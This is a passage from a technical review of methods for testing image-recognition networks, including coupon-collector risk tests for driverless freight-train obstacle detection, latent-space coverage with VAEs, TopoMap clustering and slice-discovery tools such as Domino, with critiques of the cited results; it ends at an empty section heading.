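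Six of the misclassified training images showed obstacles that the network missed, which is 0.01 per cent of the training set (Peleska and colleagues print 0.1 per cent). The network missed obstacles in 52 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.52 per cent. About 31 per cent of the training images show an obstacle, so if the test set has a similar mix, the network missed about 1.7 per cent of the obstacles in it. Class probabilities estimated from the training images would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the network misses obstacles.

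Peleska and colleagues conclude that the network is suitable for the sensor system of an autonomous freight train. Results on handwritten digits are weak evidence for this, because the digits are small, centred and always on a plain background.

### Drawing images until every class has appeared

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) had proposed a statistical test based on such classes. The test is for obstacle detection on freight trains that run without a driver or other staff on ordinary open track at up to 120 km/h. A network detects obstacles in camera images, and the makers need to know how likely it is to miss one.

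The test starts with the connected classes of images that the network recognises as obstacles. The testers then draw images at random from a large database of obstacles on railway tracks until every class has appeared at least once. Working out how many draws this takes is known as the coupon collector's problem.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely classes. The first image always belongs to a new class. After 99 classes have appeared, only one image in 100 belongs to the missing one, so the last class alone takes 100 draws on average. Adding the waiting times for all the classes gives

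100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100) ≈ 519 draws.

Real classes are not equally likely. If class i has probability pᵢ, the average number of draws is

E(X) = ∫ (1 − ∏(1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx

with x running from zero to infinity. To see why, imagine that images arrive at random times, one per second on average. After x seconds, class i has appeared with probability 1 − e^(−pᵢx). The product is the probability that all classes have appeared, so the expression in the outer brackets is the probability that at least one is still missing. Adding this up over time gives the average wait.

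Gleirscher and colleagues then ask whether the list of classes is complete. They suppose there is one more class that the tests have not covered. If this class has probability 0.001 and the other 100 share the rest equally, they calculate that the average number of draws needed to see all 101 rises from 519 to about 1,119.

An average is not enough for a safety argument, because the rare class could take much longer to appear. The probability that it is still missing after n draws is 0.999^n, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. If 2,995 draws produce no image outside the known classes, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that all unseen classes together have a probability below 0.001. They need new images for these draws, because the images they used to list the known classes can't also show that the list is complete.

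In this version of the test, an image outside the known classes is an obstacle that the network misses. The testers could reach the same conclusion by counting misses in a random sample, without calculating any classes. They would be unlikely to see 2,995 draws without a miss. Gleirscher and colleagues say that neither networks nor conventional image processing had miss rates below 2 per cent at the time. At that rate, a network would miss about 60 of 2,995 obstacles.

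### Counting the misses as classes

Later in 2023, Peleska and colleagues revised the test to put missed obstacles into classes too, and replaced the coupon formula with simulations, which they found easier. The probability of a miss is then roughly the total probability of all known classes of missed obstacles plus that of an unseen class. To be safe, they assume that every image in an unseen class is a miss.

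The testers draw images in batches, each large enough to contain every known class. They average the miss rate over the batches and use its variation between batches to calculate an upper limit for the true rate. The average is the total number of misses divided by the total number of images, as in simple random sampling, so sorting the images into classes doesn't make it more precise.

For comparison, Peleska and colleagues calculate how many images simple random sampling needs. If the estimated miss rate is 4 per cent, testers need 367,702 images of obstacles to be 99.9 per cent confident that the true rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher.

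Peleska and colleagues object to simple sampling mainly because obstacles that look different to people may not be independent examples for the network. They also argue that nobody can show that such a sample exercises all the relevant neurons. But independence depends on how the testers draw the images, so images drawn at random from operation are independent however the network processes them.

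There was no public collection of railway obstacles, so Peleska and colleagues illustrate the batch size with invented figures. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, making 330 classes of errors in total. If misses and false alarms each make up 2 per cent of the results, each class has a probability of about 0.00012. By the coupon formula, seeing all 330 classes at least once would take about 52,600 images on average.

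### From one network to a whole train

Gleirscher and colleagues set a limit of one dangerous miss per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). No single network comes close to this, so they combine several detectors. Each module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels fail independently and each misses 4 per cent of obstacles, the module misses 0.04² = 0.16 per cent.

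They assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice in 24 hours. One module would then have 2/24 × 0.0016, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, dangerous misses per hour (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵). The full system has three modules and stops the train whenever they disagree, so a dangerous miss requires all three to fail together:

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is about 300 times better than the limit, but only if the six channels fail independently. Suppose 5 per cent of obstacles have low contrast, and each channel misses half of these and 1.6 per cent of the others. Each channel still misses about 4 per cent of obstacles overall. But the chance that all six miss a low-contrast obstacle is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent, which gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour, 650 times the limit.

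Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for whether two channels are independent. For each channel, they identify the pixels that were essential to its answer, then use a standard statistical test to check whether the two sets of pixels are related. This may not detect shared failures, because two channels can rely on different parts of a dark coat and both miss it at night. Counting how often the channels miss the same obstacles, in all images and in each kind of scene, would be a more direct check.

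### Equal output and correct output

As with metamers, a network can give two images the same output and be right about only one. In the toy detector, a grey coat against a concrete wall and the bare wall both give the input (0.5, 0.5), so they get the same output. For a railway detector, a class based only on output can contain images of both empty track and track with an obstacle that the network misses.

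Peleska and colleagues deal with this by adding the correct label to the definition. Images in the same class must have the same output, and that output must be right for all of them or wrong for all of them. The classes are then perfectly homogeneous by definition.

This is essentially the partition that Hamlet and Taylor called perfect but useless. Someone has to label a new image before it can be assigned to a class, and the label alone shows whether the network passed. The classes can therefore help testers keep track of results, but not choose which images to test.

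The labels also cause a problem for the null curves. Peleska and colleagues require the network's answer to stay correct, or stay wrong, all along the line between two images, but only the images in the data sets have labels. The image halfway between a photograph of an empty track and one of a track with a car is a double exposure with a faint car, and it isn't clear what the right answer would be.

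### Larger networks and incomplete data

Wiesbrock and Großmann doubt that there are enough labelled images to apply the method to complex tasks. They also suspect that the connected sets may not form a manageable partition when the images are more complex than digits. In 2026, Wiesbrock was still unsure whether this way of dividing the inputs could be useful for more complex recognition systems.

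Peleska and colleagues expected the method to scale and planned to test it on realistic images next. Colour images have three numbers per pixel instead of one, and a network that can report several obstacles at once needs a different final function, but neither change affects the mathematics. The main difficulty is probably the number and size of the classes. The digit results suggest that testers may get a few very large classes, but a larger network could just as well produce thousands of small ones.

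A tester can calculate null directions for any network whose layers are differentiable almost everywhere. This includes transformers, the networks behind current language models, as well as convolutional networks. A tester could also calculate a curve between two prompts in the space of word embeddings, but couldn't type most of the inputs on it because they don't correspond to any text.

Wiesbrock also objects that the method assumes complete and representative training and validation data, so it can't reveal bias or gaps in them. The procedure partly addresses this, because the testers continue with new images and add a class whenever an image doesn't fit the existing ones. But this helps only if the new images come from a better source than the old ones. If nobody photographed the track in snow, 2,995 draws from the collection will not reveal a class of obstacles that the network misses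 only in snow, however common snow is on the railway.

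## Partitions of a separately learned feature space

Testers can use a model other than the one under test to learn the dimensions of the input space from images. This avoids two limits of classes computed from a network's weights, which apply only to that network and can't be calculated without the weights. The makers of the pedestrian detector could train a separate model on street scenes, divide its dimensions into cells, and count how many cells contain test images.

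### How a variational autoencoder works

Several of these methods use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together on images without labels. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. For each latent variable, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ. During training, the program draws a value at random from the bell curve with that mean and spread, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the drawn values. The training algorithm then adjusts both networks to reduce

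|x − x̂|² + Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where x is the original image and x̂ is the rebuilt one. In practice, a weight sets the balance between the two terms.

The first term penalises pixel differences between the two images. The second penalises each latent variable unless μ = 0 and σ = 1. A variable that has these values for every image carries no information, so training uses a variable only if it improves the rebuilt images enough to lower the first term by more than it raises the second.

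The training loss also keeps the latent variables of the training images close to a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, a tester can draw new values from this distribution and decode them into an image that resembles the training data.

### Covering combinations of latent variables

*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) applies Ostrand and Balcer's category partitioning to the latent variables. It divides the range of each variable into k sections that are equally likely under the bell curve. With k = 4, the boundaries are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Ten variables then give 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations of sections, or cells. As with operating categories, a tester can instead cover only the pairs of sections from different variables, of which there are C(10,2) × 4² = 720.

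If the latent variables of real images followed independent bell curves exactly, all the cells would be equally common in operation. By Weyuker and Jeng's result, a test set with the same number of images from each cell would then never do worse than random sampling. But such a test set needs over a million images, and covering only the pairs doesn't give the same guarantee.

Dola and colleagues proposed input distribution coverage in 2022. As *TEASMA* (2023) describes it, the tester chooses the number of latent variables, trains a VAE to keep the features separate, and measures how many combinations of sections the test set covers. Only images that resemble the training data count. *TEASMA* contrasts this with neuron-based coverage criteria, which also count unfamiliar inputs. A VAE can help identify unfamiliar inputs because, according to *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using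 Generative Models* (2021), it gives a higher probability density to images like those it was trained on than to others.

This keeps testers from raising their score with noise, but it can also exclude images they need. If the training data contain no electric scooters, the VAE may classify a photograph of one as out of distribution, so that it adds nothing to the score, even though the detector will have to detect scooters on the road.

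CIT4DNN (Dola and colleagues, 2024) generates test images from the latent space. It divides the latent variables into sections, chooses values that cover combinations of these sections, and decodes the values into images. As in DeepXplore, a test fails if two networks disagree about an image.

### Whose features the map follows

*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* notes that nobody can control which human-understandable feature a latent variable learns. In a VAE trained on handwritten digits, one variable might represent stroke thickness. A tester may be able to identify the feature afterwards, but it may still be irrelevant to the network under test. Because an encoder learns its own features, partitioning inputs by them can miss the properties that matter to the tested network, just as partitioning by a human-defined category such as weather can.

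For the pedestrian detector, the VAE's training objective makes this quite likely. Suppose that a coat covers 1,000 of the 307,200 pixels in an image, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If the VAE rebuilds a dark coat as a pale one, an error of 0.5 in each of those pixels adds 1,000 × 0.5² = 250 to the first term of the objective. An error of only 0.05 in the brightness of the whole image adds 307,200 × 0.05² = 768. Recording a slight change in overall brightness therefore reduces this term about three times as much as recording the coat. As a result, the latent variables may describe the sky and the road surface in detail but leave out the contrast on which the detector's errors depend.

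In *TOPOMAP*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) defend maps that don't depend on the tested model. Testers can use such a map when a supplier doesn't disclose a network's weights, and can keep using it after the network is retrained or replaced. De Vita and colleagues also argue for judging the map by the faults it helps to find. This is a fair standard, but it requires evidence that failure rates differ between the map's cells.

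### Moving through a latent space

Testers can also search the latent space for failures without dividing it into cells. A blend of the pixels of two photographs is a double exposure, but a decoder usually produces something more plausible if it gets a blend of the two images' latent variables:

new image = D((1 − t) × E(x₀) + t × E(x₁))

where E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and t runs from 0 at the first image to 1 at the second. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, show that this gives natural-looking digits between two handwritten ones.

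The tool SINVAD searches for images near the boundary between two of a network's answers. It encodes a photograph as latent variables, adds small random changes to them, and decodes the results. It rejects any image that doesn't change the network's answer. From the rest, it selects those whose latent variables are closest to the original's, combines them, adds more random changes, and repeats the process.

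Kang and colleagues made boundary images with SINVAD and with two methods that alter pixels directly, starting from the same images of digits and letters. More than 500 people then gave 18,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how much each image resembled each of the two classes. The confusion score was 5 minus the difference between the two ratings, so an image that looked equally like a 7 and a 9 scored 5.

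SINVAD's images were the most confusing to people. In pairwise comparisons with images from the closest rival method, SINVAD's image was more confusing more often than it was less confusing, by 26 percentage points for digits and 30 for letters. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that SINVAD searches among realistic images, where confusing a network requires an image that really is ambiguous. But if people can't tell whether a digit is a 7 or a 9, it isn't clear that a network is wrong to call it a 9. Such images show where the network's boundary is, but a tester needs clearer images to show that the boundary is in the wrong place.

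Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, try to keep the generated images closer to the originals. Their tool, LATTE, uses a type of autoencoder that replaces each part of an image's latent representation with the nearest entry from a fixed list of 512. LATTE encodes a starting image and an image from another class, called the anchor, and divides the line between their representations into ten equal steps. It moves three steps towards the anchor, replaces each part of the result with the nearest entry and decodes it. Using thousands of anchors lets LATTE explore in many directions from the same starting image.

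In the main experiment, a test counted as a failure if the network's answer differed from its answer for the starting image. Mimicry, a rival tool, repeatedly refines its images using the network's responses. The numbers of failures per 10,000 generated images were as follows.

| Network and images | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, handwritten digits | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
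| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE was also the fastest of the three, taking 51 seconds on ResNet50 compared with 198 for Mimicry. For LeNet-5, another digit network, the paper is inconsistent, giving 2,875 failures at the default setting in one place and over 4,300 in another.

Duan and colleagues don't claim that every changed answer is an error. They used DINOv2, a separate image encoder, to measure how much the generated images differed from the originals, and LATTE's images differed the least. This measure again depends on another network's features, and a person could still see a different class in an image that DINOv2 places close to the original. Duan and colleagues also varied the distance from one to five steps but didn't test zero, so it isn't clear how many answers would have changed if LATTE had only encoded and decoded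 the photographs.

In another comparison, a test failed if two networks disagreed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, 10,000 images from LATTE produced 4,726 disagreements, compared with 2,696 for CIT4DNN and 676 for SINVAD. The two networks were wrong on 6.6 and 7.6 per cent of the ordinary test images, so they could disagree on at most about 14 per cent of those, compared with 47 per cent of LATTE's images. LATTE is clearly good at finding images on which networks are unstable, but we can infer little from these numbers about how often the networks fail in use. LATTE is also designed to move towards other classes, while CIT4DNN spreads its images over the latent space, so finding fewer disagreements doesn't mean that CIT4DNN covers that space poorly.

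### A map with axes that people choose

DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues presented in 2021, is a compromise between human categories and learned features. People choose the dimensions of a map and decide how to measure them, and a search program fills the map with tests. For handwritten digits, the dimensions can include brightness and orientation. For a self-driving car, they can also include the car's behaviour, such as its maximum distance from the centre of its lane.

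The tester divides each dimension into ranges, and each combination of ranges forms a cell in a grid. The program then searches each cell for the test that comes closest to making the system fail, for example the image nearest to the boundary between two of a network's answers. This is called illumination search because the finished grid shows how close the system gets to failure under each combination of conditions.

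The makers of the pedestrian detector could choose contrast and pedestrian height as their dimensions. Dividing each into ten ranges would give them a grid of 100 cells, and the hardest tests would show that the detector performs poorly at low contrast. Unlike an operating category such as "night", contrast can be calculated from the image if someone marks the pedestrian. But the makers would first have to think of contrast, and they would need a program that generates street scenes with the properties they want. De Vita and colleagues object that both take a lot of expert work.

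### How TopoMap draws its map

De Vita and colleagues built TopoMap to group inputs automatically. It starts from an existing collection of images or other inputs and does not use the network under test.

TopoMap first computes an embedding of each input, for example with PCA or with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring inputs close together. In one configuration, it reduces the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 86 numbers.

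A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups. K-means, for example, assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The clusters form a partition, and a new image can be assigned to one of them.

When a clustering algorithm needs the number of clusters set in advance, TopoMap starts with one cluster per class, such as ten for digits. It labels each cluster with the most common class among its training inputs and checks how often this label is right for the test inputs. It then adds ten clusters and repeats the check, stopping when the average gain in accuracy over the last two rounds is below 0.1 percentage points per added cluster. This procedure uses the correct labels but not the tested network.

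This rule could stop too early for the pedestrian detector. Splitting a cluster by image contrast may not help predict whether an image contains a pedestrian, even if it separates the images the detector gets right from those it gets wrong.

Different embeddings and clustering algorithms give different maps. To choose between them, TopoMap trains a separate network for each map, the judge, to predict which cluster an original input belongs to. It then calculates how well the judge distinguishes each pair of clusters. De Vita and colleagues' formula corrects for differences in cluster size and simplifies to the average of the judge's accuracy on the two clusters. If the judge is right for 60 per cent of the inputs in cluster A and 90 per cent of those in cluster B, the result is 75 per cent. The calculation ignores inputs that the judge assigns to a third cluster, so random guessing between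 A and B would give 50 per cent.

The pair with the lowest result determines each map's score, and TopoMap selects the map with the highest score. De Vita and colleagues applied this method to six datasets.

| Dataset | Embedding | Clustering | Clusters | Score of the hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | SVD | K-means | 90 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | PCA | K-means | 40 | 92% |
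| Speech of five politicians | t-SNE | K-means | 40 | 44% |
| Reuters news articles | PCA | BIRCH | 138 | 68% |
| Udacity driving images | t-SNE | BIRCH | 9 | 99% |
| Computer-generated eyes | LDA | K-means | 27 | 92% |

SVD is closely related to PCA, LDA finds directions that separate the classes, and BIRCH builds a hierarchy of clusters. No combination was best in every case, which supports De Vita and colleagues' case for testing several. They conclude that the clusters are distinguishable on every dataset, but the judge did worse than guessing on the hardest pair of speech clusters.

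A high score also doesn't show that a cluster means anything. With K-means and a linear embedding such as PCA, each cluster boundary is a threshold on a weighted sum of pixel values, which a network can easily learn wherever the boundary lies. Another common measure, the silhouette score, ranges from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for clusters that touch or overlap. It was 0.07 for the digit clusters and 0.02 for the CIFAR-10 clusters. TopoMap may therefore be dividing a continuous range of images in a way that a network can reproduce, without finding natural groups.

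The example clusters are still fairly easy to describe. Of three clusters of the digit 5, one contains thin slanted strokes, one thick wide strokes and one thick compact strokes. Three clusters of horses differ mainly in their backgrounds, which are dark, white or light outdoor scenes. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to embeddings that mostly capture pixel-level appearance.

### Whether people see the same groups

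De Vita and colleagues also checked whether the same pairs of clusters are easy or hard to tell apart for people and for the judge. They used four questionnaires, two with digits and two with CIFAR-10 photographs, and collected 20 valid responses to each. For each of 15 pairs of clusters, participants saw 15 examples from each cluster and then sorted 20 new images between the two.

People's accuracy on a pair correlated with the judge's at 0.74 for digits and 0.35 for photographs, though the correlation for photographs just missed statistical significance. People's difficulty ratings also matched the judge's accuracy for digits but not for photographs. Most participants said they relied on the digit's value, boldness or slant, or on the photograph's subject and colour.

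De Vita and colleagues suggest that people and the judge may use different features for more complex images. They also note that CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that people can have trouble recognising what they show, and that participants saw far fewer examples than the judge did. They left the driving images out of the study because these often differ too subtly for people to group them consistently. The agreement on digits therefore gives little reason to expect a tester to understand a map of street scenes.

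### Seeded faults

To find out whether failures are concentrated in certain clusters, De Vita and colleagues used mutation testing, as Vekariya and colleagues had. They used 388 faulty networks (mutants) with 17 kinds of fault. Because training is partly random, they trained each original and each mutant 20 times. A set of test inputs exposes a fault if the mutant's performance on it differs clearly and significantly from the original's.

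A test input counts as a contributor if the mutant gets it wrong more often than the original does. The program ranks the clusters by their share of contributors and adds them in order until the selected inputs expose the fault. On average this took 9 per cent of the test inputs, which exposed the fault with a probability of 100 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen inputs. The results varied widely between datasets.

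| Dataset | Share of test inputs selected | Chance with as many random inputs | Contributors among selected inputs | Contributors among random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.5% | 42% | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 74% | 57.0% | 47.7% |
| Speech | 3.6% | 49% | 56.7% | 22.5% |
| News articles | 10.1% | 41% | 68.1% | 24.2% |
| Driving images | 30.3% | 88% | 22.3% | 17.4% |
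| Eyes | 4.0% | 99% | 80.9% | 68.0% |

As De Vita and colleagues acknowledge, the program reaches 100 per cent because it keeps adding clusters until they expose the fault. The full test set exposes all of these faults, so any partition would reach 100 per cent this way, even one that sorted images by file name, though it would probably need more clusters. The program also ranks the clusters by the mutant's errors on the same test inputs. To get this ranking for a new network, a tester would have to label the inputs and run the network on them, and would by then have found the failures.

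The shares of contributors are more informative, since they show whether some clusters have higher failure rates than others. But choosing the clusters with hindsight raises these shares too. When De Vita and colleagues added noise to the digit network's training data, about 1.4 per cent of the test images were contributors, compared with 7 per cent of the images in the selected clusters. If the 10,000 test images had been divided at random into 90 equal groups, the best group would still have contained about 5 per cent by luck. Luck can't explain the results for other faults. In a mutant with overlapping output classes, 97 per cent of the selected digit images were contributors, compared with 12 per cent of the whole test set. That fault may well affect particular digits most, so sorting the images by digit could have worked too.

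Hindsight is an even bigger problem for the mutants that the full test set did not expose. For digits, TopoMap's clusters exposed these mutants with a probability of 93 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random images. But the program had selected the clusters in which the mutant did worse and then tested whether it did worse there. This can produce a significant difference even if the mutant is no worse overall. To rule this out, testers would have to rank the clusters on one set of images and test the mutants on another.

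The driving images, which are the closest to the pedestrian detector's inputs, gave one of the weakest results. TopoMap needed 30 per cent of them, and random selection did nearly as well.

De Vita and colleagues also compared TopoMap with DeepGini, which uses the tested network's own output probabilities. DeepGini gives each image a score of 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each class, and selects the images with the highest scores. An image with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, and one with 1 and 0 scores 0. When both methods selected the same number of digit images, 45 per cent of DeepGini's were contributors, compared with 25 per cent of TopoMap's. De Vita and colleagues call the difference relatively small, but TopoMap had used the network's errors to rank its clusters, information that DeepGini doesn't need.

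The seeded faults also leave out an important kind of failure. An image that every copy of the original network gets wrong can't be a contributor, because the mutant can't get it wrong more often. If every copy of the pedestrian detector missed a man in a dark coat at night, his image would never count, however well a map separated it from the others.

### One map for several networks

For a map to be reusable, the same clusters should be difficult for different networks. The mutants provide some evidence of this. The cluster that the program selected most often was among those it chose for 68 per cent of the digit mutants and 65 per cent of the driving mutants, but only 27 per cent of the CIFAR-10 mutants. Since each mutant is a variation on one original network, this is stronger evidence for reusing a map after retraining than for reusing it with a different design.

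De Vita and colleagues compared TopoMap with DeepHyperion on six networks of different designs, using only handwritten digits because they could not run the comparison on other data. They measured how well each map separated the images a network got wrong from the rest. TopoMap did better for three of the networks and DeepHyperion for the other three. So a map can suit one network and not another, even when both do the same task with the same images.

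They also describe the low impurity of both maps as a sign of effective separation. Impurity is the average of 2m(1 − m) over the clusters, where m is the share of critical images in a cluster. If the most uncertain 5 per cent of images were spread evenly over all clusters, the impurity would be 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, which is also close to zero. With uncertainty measured by DeepGini, TopoMap's impurity was between 0.03 and 0.05 for three of the networks and above 0.1 for the others.

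TopoMap has a clearer advantage over DeepHyperion on the seeded faults. Contributors made up 96 per cent of the images in its selected clusters, compared with 88 per cent in DeepHyperion's cells. For the faults that the full test set did not expose, the figures were 89 and 77 per cent. De Vita and colleagues split both maps by digit to make them comparable, which gave almost 400 small groups. The selections averaged only about three to five images out of 10,000. A group with a single image scores 100 per cent if that image is a contributor, so these figures are weak evidence about larger regions of the map. A more certain advantage of TopoMap is that nobody had to choose and measure the features.

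### Diversity without cells

A tester can also use a separate encoder to measure how varied a test set is without dividing the space at all. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, to turn each test image into a list of features. They put these lists into the rows of a matrix V and calculated the geometric diversity of the set:

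G = det(V × Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. G is the square of the volume that the feature vectors span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6) instead, G falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and if the two images have the same features, it is 0. A single duplicate therefore reduces the score of any set to zero, and so does having more images than features. Testers have to remove duplicates and choose a layer of the encoder with enough features.

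Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between a test set's diversity and the share of its images that a network got wrong. They argue that this share is misleading because many errors can have the same cause. They therefore clustered the misclassified images by VGG-16 features, correct class and predicted class, and counted each cluster as one fault. More diverse test sets revealed more of these faults.

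To check that the clusters correspond to causes, they retrained two networks with 85 per cent of the images in a cluster and tested them on the rest. The retrained networks correctly classified many of the remaining images, all of which the original networks had misclassified. This suggests that the images in a cluster share something that a network can learn.

The correlation is partly built in, because the diversity measure and the clusters both use VGG-16's features. A test set that is spread widely over VGG-16's feature space will tend to reach more clusters in that space, whatever the tested network does. Researchers could instead measure diversity with one encoder and group the failures with another. The choice of encoder also affects what counts as diverse. Of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues first tested on conflicting shapes and textures, VGG-16 relied on texture the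 most. A set of street scenes with many different road surfaces and walls might therefore count as diverse even if every pedestrian in it wore a pale jacket.

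## Finding failing groups and describing them in human terms

Suppose the makers of the pedestrian detector find a cluster of 200 similar scenes, cluster 17, in which it misses 30 per cent of the people. Unless they work out what the scenes have in common, they can't tell a driver what to record. They also can't write a requirement about these scenes, because a requirement has to state when it applies. A safety argument has to cover the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), so they can't cite cluster 17 in one until they know which conditions it belongs to.

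A slice is a group of inputs that share some property and on which a model may do worse than on the rest. The search for such groups is called slice discovery. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, want these groups to match dimensions that safety experts have already defined. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that learns its network misses stop signs in snow. The company could record more snowy roads or delay the launch in snowy regions. If the description is wrong, the company wastes its effort on the recordings, and retraining on them may make the network worse on other scenes.

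It is hard to find a group of inputs that the network often fails on and that a person can also describe. A high failure rate alone is easy to get, since a tester can put every missed pedestrian in one group.

### Clustering errors and captioning the clusters

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that automatically finds failing groups and describes them in words. The method starts with CLIP, a network trained to match images with written descriptions. CLIP embeds images and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a snowy street should be close to the words "a snowy street".

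Domino then sorts the images into slices with a mixture model. Each slice has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, a typical correct label and a typical answer from the tested network. For each image, the program calculates

P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(answer | slice)^γ

and adds up the results over all slices. It adjusts the slices until these sums are as large as possible for the images as a whole. With γ = 0, the program ignores errors and groups images only by their embeddings. A large γ makes it group them mainly by type of error, for example putting all missed pedestrians together whatever they look like.

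To name a slice, Domino takes the average embedding of its images, subtracts the average embedding of the most common class in the slice, and chooses the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference. Suppose a slice of missed pedestrians has an average embedding of (0.8, 0.5), and the average for all pedestrians is (0.8, 0.1). The phrase "a pedestrian" has the embedding (1, 0), and "a dark coat" has (0.28, 0.96). Without the subtraction, Domino would choose "a pedestrian", whose dot product is 0.80 compared with 0.70 for "a dark coat". That phrase is accurate but doesn't distinguish the slice from other pedestrians. The difference is (0, 0.4), so Domino instead chooses "a dark coat", whose dot product is 0.38 compared with 0 for "a pedestrian".

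Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a slice on which the model was known to do worse. The data were photographs of faces and objects, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and in others a property such as a chest drain did not occur together with the condition it usually accompanies. Domino found only 36 per cent of the slices, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

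For the photographs, Domino ranked thousands of phrases as descriptions of each slice. The top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym of it in 35 per cent of the rare slices, 41 per cent of those with a misleading correlation and 39 per cent of those with wrong labels. The right name was among the top ten phrases about half the time.

The choice of embedding made a large difference. With photographs and trained models, CLIP found slices no better than a large image network trained without text, so text seems to have helped mainly with naming them. Both did much better than the tested network's own last-layer activations. With those activations, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belonged to the known group was nearly 15 percentage points lower. The gap was much smaller for misleading correlations, probably because a network that relies on a misleading feature, such as a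 chest drain, has to represent it.

The benchmark counts only slices that people had already labelled, so its results don't settle whose features a tester should use. An embedding that follows human concepts has an advantage in finding those slices. If a network also failed on a group that nobody has a word for, finding that group would not have raised any method's score.

### Fitting a direction from easy to hard

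Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction instead of clusters. They take images that the tested network was not trained on, compute their CLIP embeddings and mark whether the network classified each image correctly. For each class, they then train a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to separate the correctly classified images from the others, as for a concept vector. The classifier gives a direction from the images the network tends to get right to those it tends to get wrong.

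The tester also writes a general caption r, such as "a photo of a pedestrian", and a list of more specific ones, such as "a photo of a pedestrian in a dark coat". For each specific caption c, the program computes

ĉ = (c − r) / |c − r|

which represents what the extra words add. The caption whose ĉ points furthest towards the errors becomes the name.

In one experiment, a network classified faces as old or young after training on photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33 per cent of the images, but 89 per cent of those that the method flagged as likely errors. In another, Jain and colleagues removed most training images of one subclass from each of 20 classes, for example most beavers from the aquatic mammals. The caption that the method ranked first named that subclass for 16 of the 20 classes. This test was easier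 than Domino's, because each class had only five possible captions, so a random guess would be right a fifth of the time.

Their results on chest X-rays, where nobody had planted a weakness, show how hard it can be to name a failing group. The network's task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the images of healthy patients that the method flagged were blurrier and darker than the rest. Many were also anterior-posterior images, which doctors can take of patients too ill to stand. Such images made up 38 per cent of the class, 55 per cent of the network's errors and 60 per cent of the flagged images. These figures put the network's error rate at about 18 per cent on anterior-posterior images and 9 per cent on the others. The position clearly matters, but a tester can't tell from the direction whether the network responds to the position, the blur or signs of illness that come with both.

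A single direction could also fail on the pedestrian detector. Suppose CLIP represents dark clothing along one direction and snow along another, but doesn't represent contrast. The detector misses dark coats on dark roads and pale coats in snow, and finds the other two combinations. No straight boundary can separate the misses from the successes, because the two kinds of miss have the same average position as the two kinds of success. A clustering method could at least put the two kinds of miss in separate clusters. Jain and colleagues say their method finds only the most prominent failure pattern in each class. They judge how consistent the errors are by the classifier's accuracy on held-out images, which would be poor in this example.

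A direction can be useful even without a name. Jain and colleagues used a direction to pick extra training images from a pool they already had, and this improved accuracy on the rare subclasses more than picking images at random or picking those on which the network had low confidence. The makers of the detector could therefore use an unnamed direction to search old recordings, though they would still need a name for it to plan new ones.

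HUDD (2021), a debugging tool for deep networks, groups failures by how the tested network processed them. For each image the network gets wrong, HUDD calculates a heatmap that scores how much each part of the image, or each neuron in a layer, contributed to the answer. It then measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and repeatedly merges the closest groups. An engineer looks at the images in each group and tries to name the cause. These groups reflect how the tested network processes images more closely than CLIP's do, but they contain only failures, so if every image in a group shows an umbrella, the engineer still doesn't know how often the network succeeds with umbrellas.

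### What people conclude from the clusters

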